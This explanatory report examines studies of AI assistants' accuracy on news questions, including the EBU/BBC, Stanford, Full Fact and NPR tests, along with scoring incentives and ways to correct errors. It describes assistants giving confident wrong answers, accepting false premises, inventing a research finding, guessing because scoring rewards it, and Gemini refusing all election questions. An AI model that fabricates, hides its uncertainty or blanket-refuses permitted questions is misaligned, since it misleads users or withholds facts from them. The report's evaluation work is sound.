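In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether each answer kept opinion separate from fact.

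| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

Counting minor faults as well, 81% of the answers had something wrong with them, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

The EBU's headline, that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", overstates the result, because the 45% includes answers with serious sourcing problems, such as a missing attribution, that may still give the news correctly. The 20% with major accuracy problems is a better estimate of how often the assistants misinformed people, and that rate is still bad.

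The 45% also depends heavily on one product. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%:

(4 × 45% − 76%) ÷ 3 ≈ 35%

Most of Gemini's problems were with sourcing. ASIS reports significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

The judges worked for organisations that compete with these products for an audience, and the EBU has used the results to press regulators for action. But a broadcaster's own journalists are most likely to notice when an assistant has garbled one of its stories. A blind comparison with answers written by people would have addressed the concern about bias.

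Assistants had improved since the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, in which 51% of answers had significant issues. ASIS gives a figure of 37% for the later study, which presumably covers only the BBC's share of the answers, since the overall figure was 45%. The EBU wanted to repeat the study on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that it was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026.

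### Same-day news in six languages

In a newer Stanford study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants could find one specific fact in that day's news. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they had a language model turn articles from six regional BBC services into 150 questions, 25 for each service. The questions asked for facts such as the host city of peace talks or the time and place of a car crash, and each had five possible answers. Six assistants with web search switched on each answered all 2,100 questions.

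| Assistant | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

This is a big advance on 2022, when the best systems got about 60% on a comparable test that used weekly news quizzes. Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' study and best here, partly because Google had newer models by then and partly because tests like this one don't penalize an assistant for naming the wrong source for a correct fact. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok means little, since Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions.

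On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked AI assistants the same news questions with and without five possible answers to choose from. Without the options, which is how people ask about the news, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 13% to 29%. The assistants ranked in the same order in both formats.

Every assistant did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy on Hindi questions was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The models read and write Hindi well, but they failed at finding the right article, and the site they cited most often for Hindi questions was the English Wikipedia. For example, one question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but an assistant answered 10% after finding an English industry site that gave 10–12%.

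Some of the gap has other causes. The BBC's Hindi service carries more local news, which is harder to find in any language. The researchers also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where a search may favour English pages.

The example of the sailors also shows a weakness in the scoring. The industry site may be as reliable as the BBC, so some "errors" are disagreements between two sources. But if someone asks in Hindi about a story in the Hindi news and the assistant gives a figure from an English website, it should at least tell them that the figure came from a different source.

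An assistant's reliability on today's news depends mostly on its search. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the search had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct page. With search switched off, accuracy on the questions from the BBC's American and Canadian service dropped to between 51% and 61%.

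A link in an answer is poor evidence that the assistant's search went well. Depending on the assistant, between 85% and 98% of answers cited at least one web page, and the assistants that cited most often were not reliably the most accurate. Three of the six assistants almost never cited the BBC, although every question came from a BBC article. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from copying its website, so an assistant that complies has to rely on another source's version of the story.

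### Questions with a mistake in them

None of those questions contained factual errors, but real ones often do, because people misremember names or mix up two events. Suzgun and colleagues tested the effect of such errors over four days, using questions whose facts they had slightly altered. They added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer".

One question concerned an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The BBC's article described the nine people who died, but the altered question asked for the make-up of "the group of six survivors". One option correctly described the dead, as six friends and three guides. The numbers in all five descriptions add up to nine rather than six, so addition alone was enough to reject them all.

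The four assistants in this test got between 88% and 96% of ordinary questions right. With the altered ones they did much worse:

| Assistant | Right answers | False premises flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Picking options at random would have scored 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

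Claude's results are odder than GPT-5's, because it flagged the mistake in 78 questions out of 100 but chose the right option in only 46. It therefore answered at least 32 questions wrongly after identifying the problem. The study counted flags anywhere in the model's reasoning, which users may never read. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, attributes Grok's first place to its search, which often found the correct facts even when Grok didn't challenge the question anywhere in its reasoning.

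These figures come from 100 questions per assistant, all in English and all written to mislead, so they do not measure how often the assistants err on ordinary muddled questions. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

A test in the summer of 2026 had a much better result. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The chatbots mostly debunked the other stories too. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI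 chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

The two results are compatible. A false story about a famous monastery soon attracts rebuttals, and an assistant that searches the web will find them. Nobody had rebutted the altered avalanche question, because the researchers had just made it up. Assistants can therefore do very well on well-known lies and still accept a small mistake that nobody has corrected.

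Evaluations should also compare assistants with what people would otherwise use. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned as much about politics from conversational AI as from searching on their own. People who search on their own can also land on the wrong page.

### Answers that changed after a fact check

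Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested how AI assistants answer questions about a claim before and after a rebuttal exists. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were about to check and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. They asked again after Full Fact published its article.

Over five months, 39 major errors were recorded. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Grok misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

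Full Fact's list has 33 entries from before its articles appeared and six from after. Some entries cover several assistants that failed on the same claim. All the assistants that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after the article came out. Two Gemini models still treated a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, while Grok and the third Gemini model drew on the fact check and got it right. Grok also dropped an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but in its new answer it denied that he was the mayor.

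The 39 errors cannot be converted into an error rate because Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked. It also chose to ask about claims that were already misleading people, and such questions are harder than most questions about the news.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used an interface meant for software developers, which differs from the ChatGPT most people use, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, which is a fair objection for two of the three. It also said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it repeated the test. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so it repeated only the easier half of the experiment.

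A second project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, tracks how chatbots' answers change over time. Staff asked five leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as voter ID. The most common errors, either of which could lose a benefit claimant money, were presenting old figures as current and giving a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied in all four.

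### When a guess pays

A template for match reports leaves out the sentence about the crowd if the attendance field is empty, but an AI assistant can produce an answer even when its search finds nothing. The largest group of errors in the Stanford audit arose this way. The audit's scoring gave no advantage to declining to answer, since its ordinary questions had no "don't know" option and a missing answer counted as wrong.

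OpenAI's researchers have argued that this kind of scoring teaches language models to guess. As an invented example, suppose an assistant gets 100 questions about the news. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, a 60% chance on each of 20 and a 20% chance on each of the other 20. Here are three policies, each scored in two ways. In both, a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing.

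| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 73 | 27 | 0 | 73 | −8 |
| Answer if at least 60% sure | 69 | 11 | 20 | 69 | 36 |
| Answer if at least 75% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

If errors carry no penalty, answering every question scores highest, and training that rewards a high score will push a model towards doing so. Deducting three points for each error makes the cautious policy score highest, and answering every question then scores lower than answering none.

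The threshold follows from the penalty. Call the chance of being right p and the cost of an error c. An answer then earns, on average,

p − c × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a cost of three points, that is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. At exactly 75%, the average gain of 0.75 points equals the average loss of 3 × 0.25. A cost of one point sets the threshold at 50%, and a cost of nine points sets it at 90%.

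On this scale, an assistant that answered all of Stanford's questions without answer options, at the average accuracy of 71%, would score 71 − 3 × 29 = −16 per 100 questions. It could do better only by identifying which answers to withhold, which is hard because it requires a good estimate of p. If errors lose three points and a model estimates p at 80% when the true chance is 60%, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points each time (0.6 − 3 × 0.4). Templates don't have this problem because their fields are either filled or empty.

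Abstention also doesn't help when the search returns the wrong page. The assistant that answered 10% to the question about sailors had a source, just as Quakebot had an official alert for the 1925 earthquake. Both systems had a value to report, so to abstain they needed some sign that the value might be wrong.

The most careful policy in the table leaves 40 questions unanswered, 16 of which the assistant would have got right. A company that sells an assistant will worry about losing customers who are told "I don't know" too often.

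Refusing to discuss a whole subject is a cruder method. Before the British election of July 2024, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* put 100 questions to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Gemini often declined to discuss the election at all. A blanket refusal prevents errors, but it also withholds facts that the model would almost certainly get right, such as the date of the vote.

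An assistant that is unsure can still answer and say that it is unsure. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools by giving them extracts from news articles and asking for the headline, publisher, date and web address. ChatGPT got 134 of 200 articles wrong, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined. Accuracy has risen a great deal since that test in early 2025, which makes it more valuable for assistants to say when they are unsure, because people stop checking a source that is nearly always right.

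Users seem to judge assistants by the errors they notice. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinking*, 43% of people who look up facts with AI every day rated chatbots at six or more out of ten for trust, the same as for broadsheet newspapers. Among everyone who uses AI for facts, 35% of those who said they rarely or never encountered hallucinations rated chatbots this highly, compared with 21% of those who said they encountered them often. Judging assistants this way is sensible only if people can recognise hallucinations, and the one in nine daily users who reported never encountering any have probably done so without noticing.

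### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published documents on how their models should behave, and both cover uncertainty. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A penalty for errors would produce the same order, but a test that counts only right answers gives the last three the same score.

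Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge when it is unsure or doesn't know, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. When helping a journalist, Claude should source and check facts as an excellent journalist would. Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even while playing a character with another name. European law separately requires telling users that they are dealing with a machine.

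These rules are stricter than most newspapers' AI policies, which cover when staff may use a tool but not how sure they must be that a sentence is true. They are also harder to enforce. An editor can ask a reporter for a source before publication, while a developer has to train a model to follow the rules and then measure how often it does.

The Stanford audit offers a rough check of whether GPT-5 follows OpenAI's ranking. The model came out several months after that version of the ranking first appeared, and on the altered questions it mostly gave wrong answers with no sign of doubt, the outcome ranked last. The audit is not a fair test of Anthropic's constitution, because the Claude model in it was released in 2025. Full Fact's daily questions are more recent, and its researchers still found chatbots presenting outdated facts as current and attributing claims to sources inconsistently.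 None of these tests checked whether an assistant admits to being an AI.

Developers could make compliance much easier to judge by publishing both how often their assistant answers questions about recent news and how often those answers are right. Either number alone is easy to improve, because an assistant can raise its answer rate by answering everything and its accuracy by answering only the easiest questions.

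### Who corrects an answer that one person saw

When a newspaper prints an invented quotation, every reader sees the same words, and the paper can publish a correction where the mistake appeared. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so two people who ask the same question on the same afternoon may get different facts, and neither has any reason to compare answers.

An assistant's answers can vary, which makes its errors hard to establish. Full Fact and Google reported opposite results for the same claims, and both may have accurately described the answers they received. To prove what an assistant said, a user needs to have saved the conversation, whereas a newspaper's errors can be shown on the printed page.

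Answering privately also removes the outsiders who catch most newspaper errors. A reader found the false Poilievre quotation because the article was public. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a study of poetry workshops. The summary included a false finding that poetry improves memory by 27%. The study had not measured memory, which Illingworth knew only from having written it. Anyone else given that summary would have had nobody to correct the figure.

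When an answer does improve, no one tells the people who received the earlier version. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the Ryanair picture on the day it appears, and the assistant wrongly tells 6,000 of them that it is real. The next day the assistant finds a fact check and answers everyone who asks correctly. Its error rate has fallen to zero, but the first 6,000 people still believe the picture is real, just as readers who never reopen a news article miss a silent edit to it.

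Only the company that runs an assistant has a record of who asked what, so a publisher whose story the assistant garbled can't reach the people who received the wrong version. The BBC could complain about the Mangione alert because someone had kept a picture of it, but it had no list of the phones that displayed it. A fact-checker can change an assistant's later answers, as Full Fact did, without knowing who received the earlier ones.

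For a serious error that it knows about, the company could use that record. It could search recent conversations for answers that repeated the false claim and show those users a notice the next time they opened the app:

> On 3 March you asked whether a picture of a broken aircraft window was real. Our answer was wrong. The picture is a fake. Here is a fact check.

Searching people's conversations for this purpose would obviously reduce their privacy, though software could do it without any employee reading the conversations, and users could opt out. Notices wouldn't reach people who delete their conversations or never log in. The company would also have to decide which errors are serious enough for a notice. It should surely send one for a false claim about a missile attack, but probably not for a wrong darts result.

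A public list of known errors would cost less and raise no privacy problem. For each error, it would give the false claim, the correct one and the dates on which the assistant got it wrong. Few users would read it, just as few people read a newspaper's corrections column, but journalists, fact-checkers and rival companies would. A developer that had to add to the list every week would therefore have a reason to prefer an assistant that sometimes declines to answer.

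Neither method would have helped with the poetry study, because nobody at Anthropic could have known that the 27% figure was false. The assistant can only prevent errors like that one before it answers, by finding the passage that supports a number or leaving the number out.
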